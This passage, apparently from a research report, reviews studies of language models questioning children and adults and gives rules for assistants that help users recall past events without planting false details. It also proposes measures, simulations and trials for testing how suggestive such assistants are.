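| GPT-4, rewritten instructions | 67.8% | 28.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2, rewritten instructions | 18.0% | 73.6% | 4.9% |

In the paper's headline comparison, GPT-4 used 67.8% invitations and the psychologists used 5.4%. However, the psychologists never saw the rewritten instructions and had to rely on their memory of the original ones. They also had no special training in interviewing children. When GPT-4 had the same instructions as the psychologists, its lead in invitations was much smaller, and it asked option-posing questions about as often as they did.

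The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. An earlier version of GPT-4 sorted the questions by type, matching a human expert about 85% of the time. A rule then marked any question that began with a word such as "could" or "did" as option-posing, so a model could raise its score by writing "Tell me more about John" instead of "Could you tell me more about John?" This difference in wording matters little to adults. The researchers did not score whether questions were suggestive, because that often depends on what the child has already said.

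GPT-4 was also inconsistent. When it was given the same excerpt 30 times with the rewritten instructions, its most common type of question typically made up about 72% of its responses. A single good question is therefore weak evidence that a model will ask a similar one next time.

In the whole interviews, GPT-4 Turbo questioned 16 avatars, on-screen simulated children whose answers come from a program. A researcher read its questions aloud in Japanese and typed in the replies. Each interview lasted up to ten minutes. Järvilehto and colleagues compared the results with earlier interviews by Japanese students and by professionals (clinical psychologists and police officers). Some of these interviewers had already done practice interviews and received feedback on their questions.

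| Interviewer | Recommended questions | Non-recommended questions | Share recommended | Correct details, out of nine | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no feedback | 8.1 | 8.8 | 44% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Students, after feedback | 9.8 | 5.9 | 59% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Professionals, no feedback | 12.3 | 14.5 | 44% | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Professionals, after feedback | 18.8 | 6.8 | 71% | 5.4 | 0.9 |
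| GPT-4 | 8.7 | 17.7 | 33% | 1.6 | 0.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4 asked more non-recommended questions than professionals did, 17.69 compared with 6.81. The 6.81 is for professionals who had practised and received feedback, and GPT-4 did clearly worse than this group. Professionals in their first interview, who had not received feedback, asked 14.50, and the difference between them and GPT-4 could be due to chance.

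GPT-4's interviews produced the fewest wrong details because most of them barely touched on the suspected abuse, so the simulated children had little opportunity to say anything false about it.

### Why the interviews went badly

In the paper, GPT-4 did better on single excerpts than in whole interviews, but the two tests differed in several other ways. The paper also does not track question quality from turn to turn, so it cannot show that GPT-4 began well and then declined.

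Live interviews seem harder for people too. On the excerpts, 65% of the psychologists' questions and 60% of the other participants' were a recommended type. In the avatar interviews, the figure was 44% for both students and professionals who had received no feedback. The participants and scoring differed, so the comparison is rough. GPT-4's share fell further, from 57% on the excerpts with the original instructions, or 96% with the rewritten ones, to 33% in live interviews.

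The instructions may explain part of the fall. In the avatar interviews, a short prompt instructed GPT-4 to ask open questions, never ask leading ones, and keep to one detail at a time. Unlike the rewritten instructions for the excerpts, this prompt contained no sample questions. It also instructed GPT-4 to ask "cross-checking" questions to verify what the child said, which may have encouraged closed questions.

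The prompt was short because longer ones had done worse. Järvilehto, an experienced interviewer, had tried out several prompts while playing a child. When the prompt included detailed guidelines and interview protocols, the model's questions became long and complicated and often had several parts. A shorter prompt with a few direct rules worked better. These trials were informal, and the paper reports no counts. The excerpt test did produce counts, but its rewritten instructions had more direct examples as well as less explanation, so brevity may not have been what helped. Still, developers should not assume that pasting a whole interviewing manual into an assistant's instructions will improve its questions. GPT-4 had the short prompt in the avatar interviews, so an overlong prompt cannot explain why they were poor.

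The transcripts show a different problem, as GPT-4 sometimes strays from the event it is asking about. In one, it asks a child about nearly collapsing while playing with someone called Hinata. The child says, "I love anime", GPT-4 asks which anime the child has been watching, and the conversation moves on to the film *Madagascar* and its penguins. In another, GPT-4 discusses the cartoon cat Doraemon. When a child says "I don't know", GPT-4 replies that the child does not have to talk, and then changes the subject or ends the interview.

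In a live interview, the interviewer has to remember the purpose of the conversation even when the child's last remark has nothing to do with it. The excerpts did not test this, because each one gave the model a written exchange and asked for only one question. A remark like "that one time with John" also makes the next invitation fairly obvious.

Järvilehto and colleagues attribute the difficulty to developers training models to respond helpfully to whatever the user has just said, while an interviewer has to keep pursuing their own purpose. Sun and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since ChatGPT-3.5 gave up early even with children who were happy to talk. But neither study varied how reluctant the children were, and the avatars volunteered unusually little information, so the explanation rests mainly on interpreting the transcripts.

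The scoring probably underrated GPT-4 somewhat. Software classified its questions, while human coders had classified the questions that people asked. The software tended to mark long questions as non-recommended, and GPT-4 often lengthened its questions by first repeating the child's words, which can be good practice in a real interview. Human coders rechecked a fifth of the software's decisions and agreed with 76.5% of those. Even if every disagreement had counted unfairly against GPT-4, its share of recommended questions would rise only to about 56%, well below the 71% for professionals after feedback.

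Language is harder to rule out as an explanation. GPT-4 wrote its questions for the excerpts in English but interviewed the avatars in Japanese, using a translated prompt. There were no English interviews for comparison. Llama 2 did not take part in the interviews because its Japanese was too weak. Weaker Japanese could explain some of GPT-4's clumsy questions, but probably not the change of subject from a child's near-collapse to cartoon penguins.

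Newer models have replaced ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none of these trials used a model released in 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current assistant would ask. Later models may well have stopped asking two questions at once. The tendency to follow the user's last remark could last longer, because it comes from what developers train assistants to do.

With an adult, basing the next question on the person's last remark is often right. If the woman turns from the argument to her father's speech, an assistant has no reason to steer her back. But if her last remark was a guess, the next question will build on that guess. One of the people who wrote a statement with GPT-4 noticed this problem and said that if you start in the wrong direction, "it will let you go further down the road".

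## What an assistant should do when a user asks for help remembering

An assistant can reduce these risks by taking care over what it asks, confirms and writes down. Nobody has tested a complete set of rules with adults recalling old personal events. The eight rules below draw on research with witnesses, children and chatbots, and some have much better support than others. They suit a user who wants to know what really happened.

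### Eight rules and their support

| Rule | Support | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Let the user tell it first | Strong for recent events, untested for old ones | Trials of the cognitive interview and of written interviews |
| Ask one open question at a time | Strong for open questions, by analogy for "one at a time" | Interviews with children and trials with adults |
| Build on the user's own words | Moderate | A chatbot trial with adults and field studies with children |
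| Leave questions with options until last | Strong for children, weaker for adults | Laboratory and field studies |
| Accept "I don't know" | Moderate | Experiments that made people guess |
| Be warm to the person without confirming the content | Strong | Experiments on feedback with adults, children and a chatbot |
| Add no details when summarising or drafting | Strong on the harm, untested as a remedy | Experiments on misinformation and repetition |
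| Keep remembered, inferred and recorded material apart | Mostly by analogy | Research on source monitoring |

The user's first account of an event is the only one free of the assistant's wording. If the assistant already has details of the event from an earlier chat, it should not mention them until the user has finished that account.

The assistant should ask one question at a time. If a reply contains three questions, the user may answer only the last and easiest, and ignore the open invitation to describe what she remembers. No experiment with adults has isolated this effect, but asking questions singly has little downside. An open question can also contain a false premise, as it did in the Irish mall study, so the assistant should ask only about events the user has brought up.

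To build on the user's words, an assistant should repeat them exactly. Adults in the trial by Minhas and colleagues gave more descriptive details when a chatbot did this. But if the user's last remark was a guess, the next question should instead go back to something she said she remembers.

An assistant can offer options more freely to an adult than an interviewer could to a child, since merely mentioning something did no clear damage to memory in Loftus's school bus experiment. A plain yes/no question is therefore acceptable when the assistant needs a particular fact, such as whether the user kept any messages from that day. If the assistant offers a list of possibilities, the list should include "something else" and "I don't remember".

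At the start, the assistant can tell the user that it did not witness the event and that gaps in memory are normal. General warnings can make users doubt true memories, so one reminder is enough. After that, the assistant should warn her only about its own mistakes, for example by writing, "I brought up the shouting. You hadn't mentioned it." When she says she doesn't know, it should move to another part of her account rather than rephrase the question.

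An upset user wants sympathy and may leave if the assistant treats her like a witness. The research gives no reason to withhold sympathy, but it does give a reason to direct it at her effort and present feelings, which the assistant can respond to without knowing what happened. For example, "I'm sorry this still hurts" is as kind as "I'm sorry he humiliated you" but doesn't add an event. The assistant should be equally warm when she remembers nothing.

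An assistant should choose small words carefully when it summarizes what a user remembers. "Because" can add a motive the user didn't give, and "then" can add an order. The assistant should keep every "maybe", and where a draft has a gap, it should leave a bracket for the user to fill, such as "[what he said about the house]". English lawyers who draft witness statements in business disputes already work under a similar rule.

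Keeping sources apart is the least tested of the eight rules, but it is sensible because people are poor at remembering which ideas came from a chatbot. The assistant can see the whole chat, but a month later the user has only her impression of it.

### An argument four years ago

Suppose the garden party was four years ago. The woman writes that she wants to remember the argument with her brother. She says they were in the garden and it got heated.

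The suggestive question from the original chat, about him shouting in front of everyone, would be a poor reply. A better one includes an open-ended invitation: "I wasn't there, so I can't fill in gaps, but I can help you go back over it. Tell me everything you remember about the argument, in any order, and say if you're unsure of something."

She answers that her brother said something about the house and that she told him he always did this. Later she was crying in the kitchen, and she thinks her aunt was there.

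At this point an assistant might write, "How awful to be accused of wanting the house. Whose side did your aunt take?" The question is phrased as a directive question, but it is suggestive because it assumes that the aunt was there and took a side. The sympathy is also suggestive, because nobody had mentioned an accusation. The assistant could instead use a cued invitation, such as "Thank you for going back to this. You said he said something about the house. Tell me more about that."

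The user can't remember what her brother said. Asking "Was he angry about selling it, or about who would inherit it?" would be suggestive as well as option-posing, because both options assume that he was angry and that there was a dispute she has not described. The better reply accepts the gap and moves on: "That's fine. You mentioned the garden and then the kitchen. What, if anything, do you remember in between?" This is a cued invitation about the time between two moments she has mentioned, and "if anything" makes it easy for her to answer "nothing".

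She remembers nothing in between, but adds that in the kitchen her aunt told her to let it go. Two messages ago she only thought her aunt was there. She may have remembered more, or she may have retold a guess until it felt like a memory. The assistant should ask, "How do you know she said that, as far as you can tell?", which is a directive question about the source of the memory. "So she was protecting him. Has she always done that?" would be a suggestive question, because it treats the remark as fact. If the woman finds the first question puzzling, an option-posing question is reasonable, such as "Do you remember hearing her say it, did someone tell you later, or can't you tell?" Its options suggest where the detail came from without suggesting anything about the event. She replies that she can't tell, because her mother has told the story since.

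Then she loses patience and writes, "Just tell me what probably happened."

The suggestive reply is a short, coherent story: "He probably accused you of trying to get the house. You felt cornered, he raised his voice and you ran inside." It contains no question, so a check that only classified questions would miss it. It also explains her tears, and people seem especially likely to absorb invented details that explain something they remember.

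Refusing outright is also a poor answer. She is an adult asking for an opinion, and if the assistant won't give one, a friend or another chatbot will. A more useful reply tells her what the evidence supports, then asks a directive question about what she needs now: "I can't tell what he said, because I know only what you've written. You told him he always did this, so I'd guess his remark felt familiar. That's my inference, not something you remembered. What would knowing help you with?"

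She says she is seeing him on Saturday and wonders whether to apologise. The assistant can help with this straight away, because she can say she is sorry they fell out, or ask how he remembers it, without knowing who raised their voice.

If she still wants guesses, the assistant should label them as guesses before giving them, because a warning works better before people read a false detail than after. It should offer several conflicting guesses, such as money, repairs or the care of their father, and say that it has no evidence for any of them. Conflicting guesses are harder to mistake for an account of the evening than a single complete story, although nobody has tested whether they do less harm. The assistant has a much stronger reason to decline if she intends to act on a guess, for instance by accusing him of something.

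She looks through her phone and finds a message she sent to a friend that night: "Huge row about the house. Everyone heard." The message is good evidence that the row was loud, but she may have been the loud one. The assistant could misread it and reply, "So he did shout at you in front of everyone. How did that feel?" The question sounds open but is suggestive, because it assumes he shouted. A cued invitation leaves open who was loud: "That's useful, because you wrote it the same night. What, if anything, does it bring back?"

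Finally she asks for a summary. A suggestive one would read, "In front of the guests, my brother attacked me over the house. I fled to the kitchen in tears, where my aunt told me to let it go." It is close to what she wrote and better written, which is why she might not notice that "attacked" and "fled" are new and that the doubt about her aunt has gone. A safer summary sorts the material by source:

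| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| She remembers | Her brother said something about the house. She told him he always did this. Later she was in the kitchen, crying. |
| She is unsure | Her aunt may have been in the kitchen and told her to let it go. This may come from her mother's account. |
| A message from that night | "Huge row about the house. Everyone heard." |
| The assistant inferred | Her brother's remark felt familiar to her. |
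| Still unknown | What her brother said, who raised their voice, and what happened between the garden and the kitchen. |

This summary is less satisfying than the story, but she can take it to her brother on Saturday without accusing him of anything she does not remember.

### When a mistake could do serious harm

The assistant should sometimes ask much less than it asked this woman. A user who has just seen a crime, or who may have to give evidence, should write down everything they remember before discussing it with anyone, including the assistant. The advice to write early has strong support. If the user wants guidance, the assistant can list neutral topics, such as the people present, the layout and how well they could see. It should then leave the account alone, because polishing the text or calling it convincing could harm both the user's memory and the case. Courts have also begun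 to discourage witnesses from preparing with AI.

If a user suspects abuse she doesn't remember, perhaps because she has panic attacks, the assistant should not ask her to picture her childhood home, list people who might have hurt her or treat the panic as a sign of abuse. It also should not tell her that abuse is unlikely. It can explain that symptoms cannot show whether she was abused, that panic attacks are treatable either way, and that a good therapist will help without searching for memories. It can reasonably ask a directive question such as "What has made you wonder about this?", because her suspicion may come from a memory, a podcast or another chatbot. These rules follow professional guidance for clinicians, since no trial has tested them with an assistant.

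A woman who was abused may mistake the assistant's neutrality for disbelief. If she describes something she remembers, the assistant should say that it is not doubting her and let her decide how much to tell. The same applies to someone who has always remembered abuse and is disclosing it for the first time, because she came to be heard and has not asked for help remembering.

When a child discloses harm, the assistant should reply briefly and warmly, and help the child reach a safe adult, a child helpline or the emergency services. It can thank the child for telling it and say that the child is not in trouble. It can also ask, "Are you safe right now?" This is an option-posing question, but knowing whether the child is safe matters more than the small risk to the child's memory. The assistant can leave the details to a trained interviewer, who will need an account that nobody has influenced.

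Some researchers want AI to do more of this work. *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* (2026) presents a Korean system in which a language model counsels children and then judges whether they have suffered neglect or emotional, physical or sexual abuse. It passes uncertain cases to a human counsellor. In tests on records of real counselling sessions, its judgments matched the counsellors' on all four categories in 90.7% of cases. The system was checked only against those counsellors' ratings, so the result shows agreement with professionals, not whether abuse took place.

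The system also filters out harmful questions, including suggestive ones. The researchers define suggestive questions as those that guide a child by offering predetermined answers, which fits option-posing questions better than questions that introduce a new detail. They trained the filter on 500 harmful questions written by GPT-4o and 500 questions from the real sessions, which they labelled harmless. If the human counsellors sometimes asked leading questions, the filter may have learned to allow them. Experts tested the counselling by role-play, without any children. A second model that also moves the conversation to new topics may suit screening, but a general assistant has no reason to take a child through a list of possible abuses.

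### When the user wants a good story

*GUIDELLM* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews people and writes their autobiographies. The system covers 23 topics from an established life-story interview, one per session. Its opening questions are mostly sound. For a happy childhood memory, it asks whether the person recalls one, then what happened, where, when and who was there. It also keeps a list of the events and people mentioned and uses it to build follow-ups, such as asking why a name comes up often. These follow-ups are close to cued invitations, and they can be about people as well as events.

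The system may introduce false details when it writes a chapter. Its instructions call for the content of the conversation, "vivid descriptions" and emotional impact, but contain no rule against adding details. After an eight-minute chat, one participant said the text "described in immense detail my exact experience". Nobody checked whether the participant had supplied all that detail or the model had added some and the participant had accepted it.

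The main accuracy measure would not have caught such additions. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each event the system extracted was relevant to what the user had said, and an event with invented details can still be relevant. They ran this test with simulated users based on published books, including the novel *Jane Eyre*. In principle, invented details are easy to find with such users, because the books contain their full life stories.

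The project also bears on the objection about coldness. GuideLLM has a component that detects the user's emotions and adjusts its tone, but when 45 people tried both it and plain GPT-4o, 31.1% found GuideLLM more comforting and 40% found GPT-4o more comforting. For drawing out memories, 53.3% preferred GuideLLM and 42.2% preferred GPT-4o. The gaps are only four or five people, so neither system clearly won. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that commenting more on people's feelings makes an interviewer more comforting.

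When helping with a memoir, an assistant should keep the interview notes separate from the chapter and mark any detail it invents for effect. The writer can then decide whether to keep an invented rainstorm, knowing that it was invented. Without the marks, she may reread the chapter in five years and mistake the rainstorm for a real memory.

Others want a more pleasing past for themselves. Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *I'm happy even though it's not real*, asked 12 people in Australia to use AI to edit their own photographs from about one, five and ten years earlier. Participants mostly cared less about accuracy than about how the moment had felt to them, which the researchers call "felt memory". They most often edited to strengthen a mood. One woman added sunshine to an overcast photograph because she remembered the day as very hot.

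Another participant asked the program to tidy some "Happy Birthday" balloons. It misspelled "Birthday" and changed other things in the background, but she said the result matched her memory better, because some letters had fallen off by the time someone took the original photo. She may well be right, since a photograph records only an instant and an edit can restore something true that it doesn't show.

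The case for not intervening is strongest here, because people know they are editing their own pictures and remembering serves purposes other than accuracy. But eight of the 12 participants worried that convincing edits could change their memories. One had swapped hats with a friend on a trip and used the program to put her own hat back on. She then realised that if the edited picture stayed on her phone, she might one day forget the swap. She also removed a crowd from the background of a picture and lost the pier she had used to identify the place. All 12 said that editing brought new details or associations to mind, but the study could not distinguish recovered memories from ideas prompted by the new picture.

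When a user asks an assistant to edit a picture of a past event, it should make the edit, save the original beside it and attach a note of what changed. This respects the user's choice and protects the person who will look at the picture later. The assistant doesn't need to lecture anyone about false memories. The same approach would suit people who reconstruct memories of dead relatives using chatbots that imitate them, a practice that *Remember You* (2026) examines. The case for labels is even stronger there, because the dead relative can't correct an invented conversation.

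One participant in the photo study added model houses to a picture of the moment he and his wife decided to build. He thought the models might help remind him if he ever developed dementia. But with dementia, he would have trouble remembering that there had been no models on the table.

When someone with dementia reminisces, the aim is usually pleasure and company. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that reminiscence therapy can improve mood, communication and quality of life. An assistant should avoid anything that feels like a test, so it should say "Tell me about this picture" rather than "Do you remember who this is?", which can expose a failure of memory. If the person calls a daughter by a sister's name, the assistant can follow the story without repeating or correcting the name. Open questions may tire the person, in which case simple choices are kinder, and a wrong answer about a seaside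 holiday does little harm. The assistant should return to the ordinary rules when the answer has consequences, as with medicines, money or an accusation against a carer. This advice rests on a judgement about what reminiscing is for, and trials of interview methods offer little guidance on it.

### When there is a record

A request for help finding a lost object is the easiest to handle, because the user will soon find out whether a suggestion was right. The assistant can ask "Have you checked your coat pocket?", even though this is an option-posing question that adds a detail. It can also suggest that the user retrace her steps, and list places where lost things usually turn up. If it has a record of where the object was, it can tell her.

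In *MemPal*, Maniar, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested such a system with 15 people aged 62 to 96 in their own homes. Each wore a camera around the neck while putting 20 objects in various places. A model turned the pictures into a written diary, and the wearer could later ask aloud where something was. MemPal was designed to reply "I'm not sure" if it had no record of the object.

Forty minutes later, people found 81% of objects without help and 97% when MemPal gave a correct answer, but only 72% of its spoken answers were correct. When Maniar and colleagues included searches with wrong answers, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Many of the errors came from misidentified objects. An assistant that says "I'm not sure" when its confidence is low would still give a wrong answer if it confidently mistook another object for the keys.

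Other systems record speech. Memoro, a headset that answers questions about the wearer's past conversations, increased people's confidence in their recall in a study with 20 participants, though greater confidence helps only when the system is right. In a later field study described on the MIT Media Lab's *Memoro* page, ten people aged 60 to 86 wore a new version for ten days. They used it to recover forgotten details, manage appointments and look back over their days, and came to see constant recording as less intrusive. A recording could settle what the brother said in the garden, which no interview technique can do, but it would also include everyone else at the party, who may not have agreed to be recorded.

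*REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for a memory assistant that suit any system with records. The system turns recorded speech into short entries, each linked to the passage of transcript it came from. It may answer only from those entries and must show the source. If no entry answers the question, it must report that the memory is not available. When a user corrects an entry, the system keeps the old version. The team has built a test with 250 questions, 70 of them about things nobody said, but has not yet measured how reliably the system declines to answer those 70.

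In its transcription tests, the speech recogniser got 5.7% of words wrong in clean recordings and 10.6% in the noisiest ones, but it left out fewer than 0.3% in either case. Nearly all the errors were wrong words in place of right ones. A wrong word is harder to notice than a missing one because the sentence still reads fluently, and the system will later cite that sentence as evidence. Jawaid and colleagues rely on users to check the original passage, but that passage is a transcript with the same mistake in it, so users would have to listen to the audio to find out what was said.

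An accurate record can still mislead if the assistant reads too much into it. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a chatbot that used data from people's wearable devices to discuss stress with them. In 15 sampled conversations, the data supported every statement it made about their bodies, yet participants reported that it had misread them. A fast pulse on the evening of the party, for example, could come from an argument, a dance or a flight of stairs. The assistant should report the pulse and let the woman say what it might mean.

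Most assistants already have records of past chats, but these are the easiest records to overrate. A saved note that the user "has a hostile brother" may come from something she wrote or from an inference the assistant made months ago. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) compares ChatGPT's stored memories with users' own messages to separate well-supported entries from weak inferences. An assistant should make the same distinction before it uses a note, and quote the original message where it can. Even a note that matches her message shows only what she said that day, and she may have been repeating a suggestion from the assistant.

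A user can also introduce the error by referring to a conversation that never took place. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests assistants with invented memories, using phrases such as "Do you remember when I told you about...". If the assistant has no record of the conversation, it should say so and invite her to share the memory now, because playing along would falsely confirm her account.

An assistant also shouldn't bring up a past event just because it has a record of it. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions liked specific references to shared history but disliked it when the companion raised outdated worries, repeated personal details or explained users' feelings to them unasked. When the woman returns to talk about her father's next birthday, opening with the old argument would be tactless and would have her rehearse again a version that may have come partly from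 a chat. If she asks about the argument again, the assistant should let her recount it afresh before showing her the earlier summary with its sources.

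## Measuring and training non-suggestive behaviour

A developer can cheaply check whether an assistant follows these rules by classifying its messages. Having the assistant question simulated people costs more but shows what answers its questions draw out. A trial with real people costs the most and shows what they remember afterwards. Training needs good measures too, because a model learns to do what its developer rewards.

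### Coding the assistant's messages

Sorting the questions in one interview by type takes a person between half an hour and several hours. A program developed by Szojka and colleagues does it in under a minute. They built it from RoBERTa, a small language model, using 351,920 utterances by interviewers and lawyers in Los Angeles child sexual abuse cases. More than 50 research assistants had labelled these utterances by type over 15 years. On the 15% kept back for testing, the program agreed with the human labels 95% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93.

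Experienced coders then reviewed the disagreements without knowing which label came from the program. They agreed with the program in 59% of cases and with the original coder in 38%. Human coders had often missed invitations that contained a specific detail, such as "tell me everything that happened the day you got your dog".

Kappa matters here because simple agreement can make a program look more accurate than it is. An earlier program that Szojka and colleagues review agreed with human coders on 87% of questions, but its kappa was only 0.55. Most of its training questions were open, and it misclassified 35% of the closed ones as open. Simple agreement becomes more misleading as suggestions become rarer. If one message in 50 contains a suggestion, a program that never flags anything is right 98% of the time.

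The program's four labels are invitation, wh- question (roughly a directive question), option-posing question and non-question, with none for suggestive content. "How did he touch you?" is a wh- question whether or not the child has mentioned touching, and in the garden-party chat "Whose side did your aunt take?" would look like a good directive question. "How awful to be accused of wanting the house" would probably count as a non-question, along with greetings and thanks. When a turn contains several questions, the label depends on the last one. This suits children, who usually answer the last question they hear, but an assistant can add three details in a paragraph and finish with "What happened next?", and the label would depend only on that question.

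The program rarely classifies faux invitations as real ones. After the corrections, it misclassified only 36 of 19,646 wh- questions and 5 of 19,413 option-posing questions as invitations. Real invitations that contain an added detail are a bigger problem, because a measure can detect them only by tracking who mentioned each detail.

Language models can judge whether an interviewer's questions are leading. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) describes an AI interviewer that asked people how they use AI at work. A second model scored the questions in the transcripts, treating a question as leading if it introduced new content, contained a presupposition or evaluated the person's answer. The rubric has five levels, from "strongly leading" to "classically clean", but the researchers merged the top three because they were similar. On the resulting three-point scale, SparkMe averaged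 2.96 and a rival system, MimiTalk, averaged 2.97.

Five human experts, who read 20 of the transcripts between them, saw more room for improvement than the automated judge did. They gave SparkMe 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20 for leaving the answers to the participant, a difference that could be due to chance. They also said that SparkMe's questions sometimes were wordy, had several parts or framed the topic heavily. An automated judge can therefore give a nearly perfect score despite faults that people notice.

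The rubric is poorly suited to memory conversations because it gives a question the lowest score only if the person's answer gives reason to doubt that it reflects their own experience. Suppose the woman answers a question about shouting by adding that the guests went quiet. Her answer sounds like a memory, so the judge might call the question only mildly leading, even though the suggestion has influenced her more than if she had hesitated. A judge of memory conversations should score each message before seeing the answer.

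The judge in *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has the simpler task of labelling each message as leading or not. It agreed with the middle rating of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.70 for the judge and 0.68 among the experts. But the judge reads the transcript only ten turns at a time, so if the assistant first mentioned the shouting 20 turns earlier, the shouting will look like something the woman said.

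A better measure for memory would be a running list of every detail about the event, showing who mentioned it first and whether it came as a question, an assumption or a statement. The list should include details that first appear in sympathetic remarks and summaries as well as in questions. A language model could draft it, but people would have to check a sample. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) had GPT-4o look for 14 common mistakes in interviews about what people want from software. It agreed with a human analyst on 81% of 420 judgments, but agreement ranged from 60% to 93% depending on the mistake, and leading questions were not among the 14. A model's overall agreement with human analysts is therefore weak evidence of how well it spots suggestions.

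### Simulated interviewees with hidden memories

Coding an assistant's questions shows what it asks, but not how an interviewee would answer. Researchers write a simulated interviewee's memories, so they can check every answer against those memories.

*AI avatar tells you what happened*, by Haginoya, Ibe and colleagues, describes the rules governing the child avatars that GPT-4 interviewed. Each avatar has nine details about the suspected abuse and gives them one at a time, in a fixed order. The last four contain what the interviewer needs to work out whether any abuse took place. Only a recommended question can release a detail, with a probability of 20% per question for a four-year-old avatar and 25% for a six-year-old.

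Other questions can produce false details. If an interviewer asks an avatar with no history of abuse "Did your dad hurt you?" and the program selects "yes", the avatar has made a false allegation. An avatar gives no answer to a question about something it does not "remember", but if the interviewer repeats the question, the avatar has a set chance of changing its response to "yes".

In the study by Haginoya and colleagues, 42 professionals, such as psychologists and police staff, each interviewed two avatars. In their first interviews, they asked roughly ten recommended questions and 20 others, and obtained an average of 1.2 true details about the case and 5.2 false ones. Across the interviews, the numbers of true and false details were almost unrelated (a correlation of -0.08). An interviewer who collects many true details may therefore also collect many false ones, and a score that counts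 only one kind would not show this.

InterviewPlayground uses language models to play adults instead. Ivey and colleagues created 30 simulated participants for each of three topics: managing one's weight, Asian American identity and politics, and using AI in office work. Each participant has 200 written memories, six of them relevant to the topic. When the interviewer asks a question, the program retrieves the five memories that seem closest to it, making larger random errors for participants with a poor memory. A language model then writes the answer.

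To check the simulation against people, Ivey and colleagues had five AI interviewers question 450 people, 30 for each of the 15 combinations of interviewer and topic. They also ran the same 15 studies with simulated participants. Across 12 measures, the average correlation between the simulated and human results was 0.86. It was 0.98 for the number of leading questions, but only 0.60 for how comfortable participants felt.

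The 0.98 correlation suggests that a developer doesn't need to recruit anyone to compare how often assistants ask leading questions. It is weaker evidence that the simulated people are realistic, because the number of leading questions depends mainly on the interviewer. When the researchers used a very small language model to play the participants, the average correlation fell to 0.62, but the correlation for leading questions was still 0.93.

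These participants can give false reports but cannot acquire false memories. Participants with a poor memory are instructed to often accept details that a question presupposes. An accepted detail remains in the transcript and can influence later answers in the same interview, but the paper describes no step that adds it to the participant's stored memories. A new conversation would therefore start from the same memories as before. None of the 12 measures counts false details. Experts who read excerpts could identify most of the participants' traits, such as talkativeness, but were poor at telling who had a good or bad memory.

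A simulator for testing memory assistants would need to let conversations change the simulated user's memories. For example, a detail the user accepts could enter memory with some probability, which rises if the assistant approves of the detail or repeats it. The record of where the detail came from could fade over simulated weeks. This is a proposal, and the developer would have to guess the probabilities and the rate of fading, because no experiment has measured them for memories of something like an old family argument.

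### Trials with a recorded event

Testing whether an assistant changes human memory requires human participants. A trial needs a recorded event, such as a staged dispute or a family meal that everyone present has agreed to film. Participants first write down what they remember. Researchers then randomly assign them to talk to an assistant, answer written prompts on their own, or get no help.

An interviewer who does not know which group each person was in asks for a free account a week later, and ideally again after a month or more. The interviewer then asks how sure the person is of each detail and where it came from. Some participants should have only the final interview, because an earlier one may suggest false details.

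Ordinary assistants make different suggestions to different people, which complicates the comparison. Researchers can handle this by ending the study with questions to every participant about the false details that came up in any of the chats. If an assistant told some participants that a guest had left early, the other participants' answers show how often people report this without the suggestion. Researchers can also use McCloskey and Zaragoza's hammer-and-wrench test to see whether the original memory survives.

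Such trials have to be large if suggestions are rare. Suppose 30% of people exposed to a false detail later report it, compared with 10% of those who are not. A trial needs about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the assistant introduces a false detail in only one conversation in ten, it would take about 620 conversations to get 62 exposed people. It therefore makes sense to screen assistants with coding and simulations first, and run trials only on the few that do well.

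None of the chatbot trials described so far had this whole design.

### A scorecard

The proposed scorecard below combines these measures. *T* and *F* are the numbers of true and false details in a person's delayed account, and *T*₀ and *F*₀ are the averages for people who had no help.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced details | *d* ÷ *n* | Details about the event that the assistant mentioned first (*d*), per message it sent (*n*) |
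| Accuracy | *T* ÷ (*T* + *F*) | The share of reported details that are true |
| Net gain | (*T* − *T*₀) − λ(*F* − *F*₀) | Extra true details, minus a penalty for extra false ones |
| Uptake | *u*₁ − *u*₀ | How often people report a false detail that the assistant introduced to them (*u*₁), minus how often others report it (*u*₀) |
| Overconfidence | Average confidence − accuracy | How much surer people are than they should be |

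The penalty λ is the number of true details worth giving up to avoid one false one. Its value depends on what the person will do with the memory. A detective who can check every lead might set it at 1 or lower, while someone about to accuse her brother should set it much higher. Guesses that the user asked for and the assistant labelled as guesses belong in a separate count, because offering them is a different kind of behaviour.

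Suppose people watch a filmed event, talk about it with one of two assistants, and recall it a week later. Assistant A asks many questions and offers possibilities when people get stuck. Assistant B asks a few open questions and accepts "I don't know". The figures in this example are invented.

| | No help | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True details | 20 | 32 | 27 |
| False details | 3 | 8 | 4 |
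| Accuracy | 87% | 80% | 87% |
| Average confidence | 85% | 90% | 86% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | −2 | +10 | −1 |
| Net gain if λ = 0 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Net gain if λ = 1 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Net gain if λ = 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Net gain if λ = 5 | 0 | −13 | 2 |

Assistant A scores higher than B if false details carry no penalty (λ = 0), and slightly higher if each false detail cancels out one true one (λ = 1). B scores higher once λ exceeds 1.25. People would have done better with no help than with A when λ is above 2.4, and better with no help than with B when it is above 7. Developers should therefore publish results for several values of λ.

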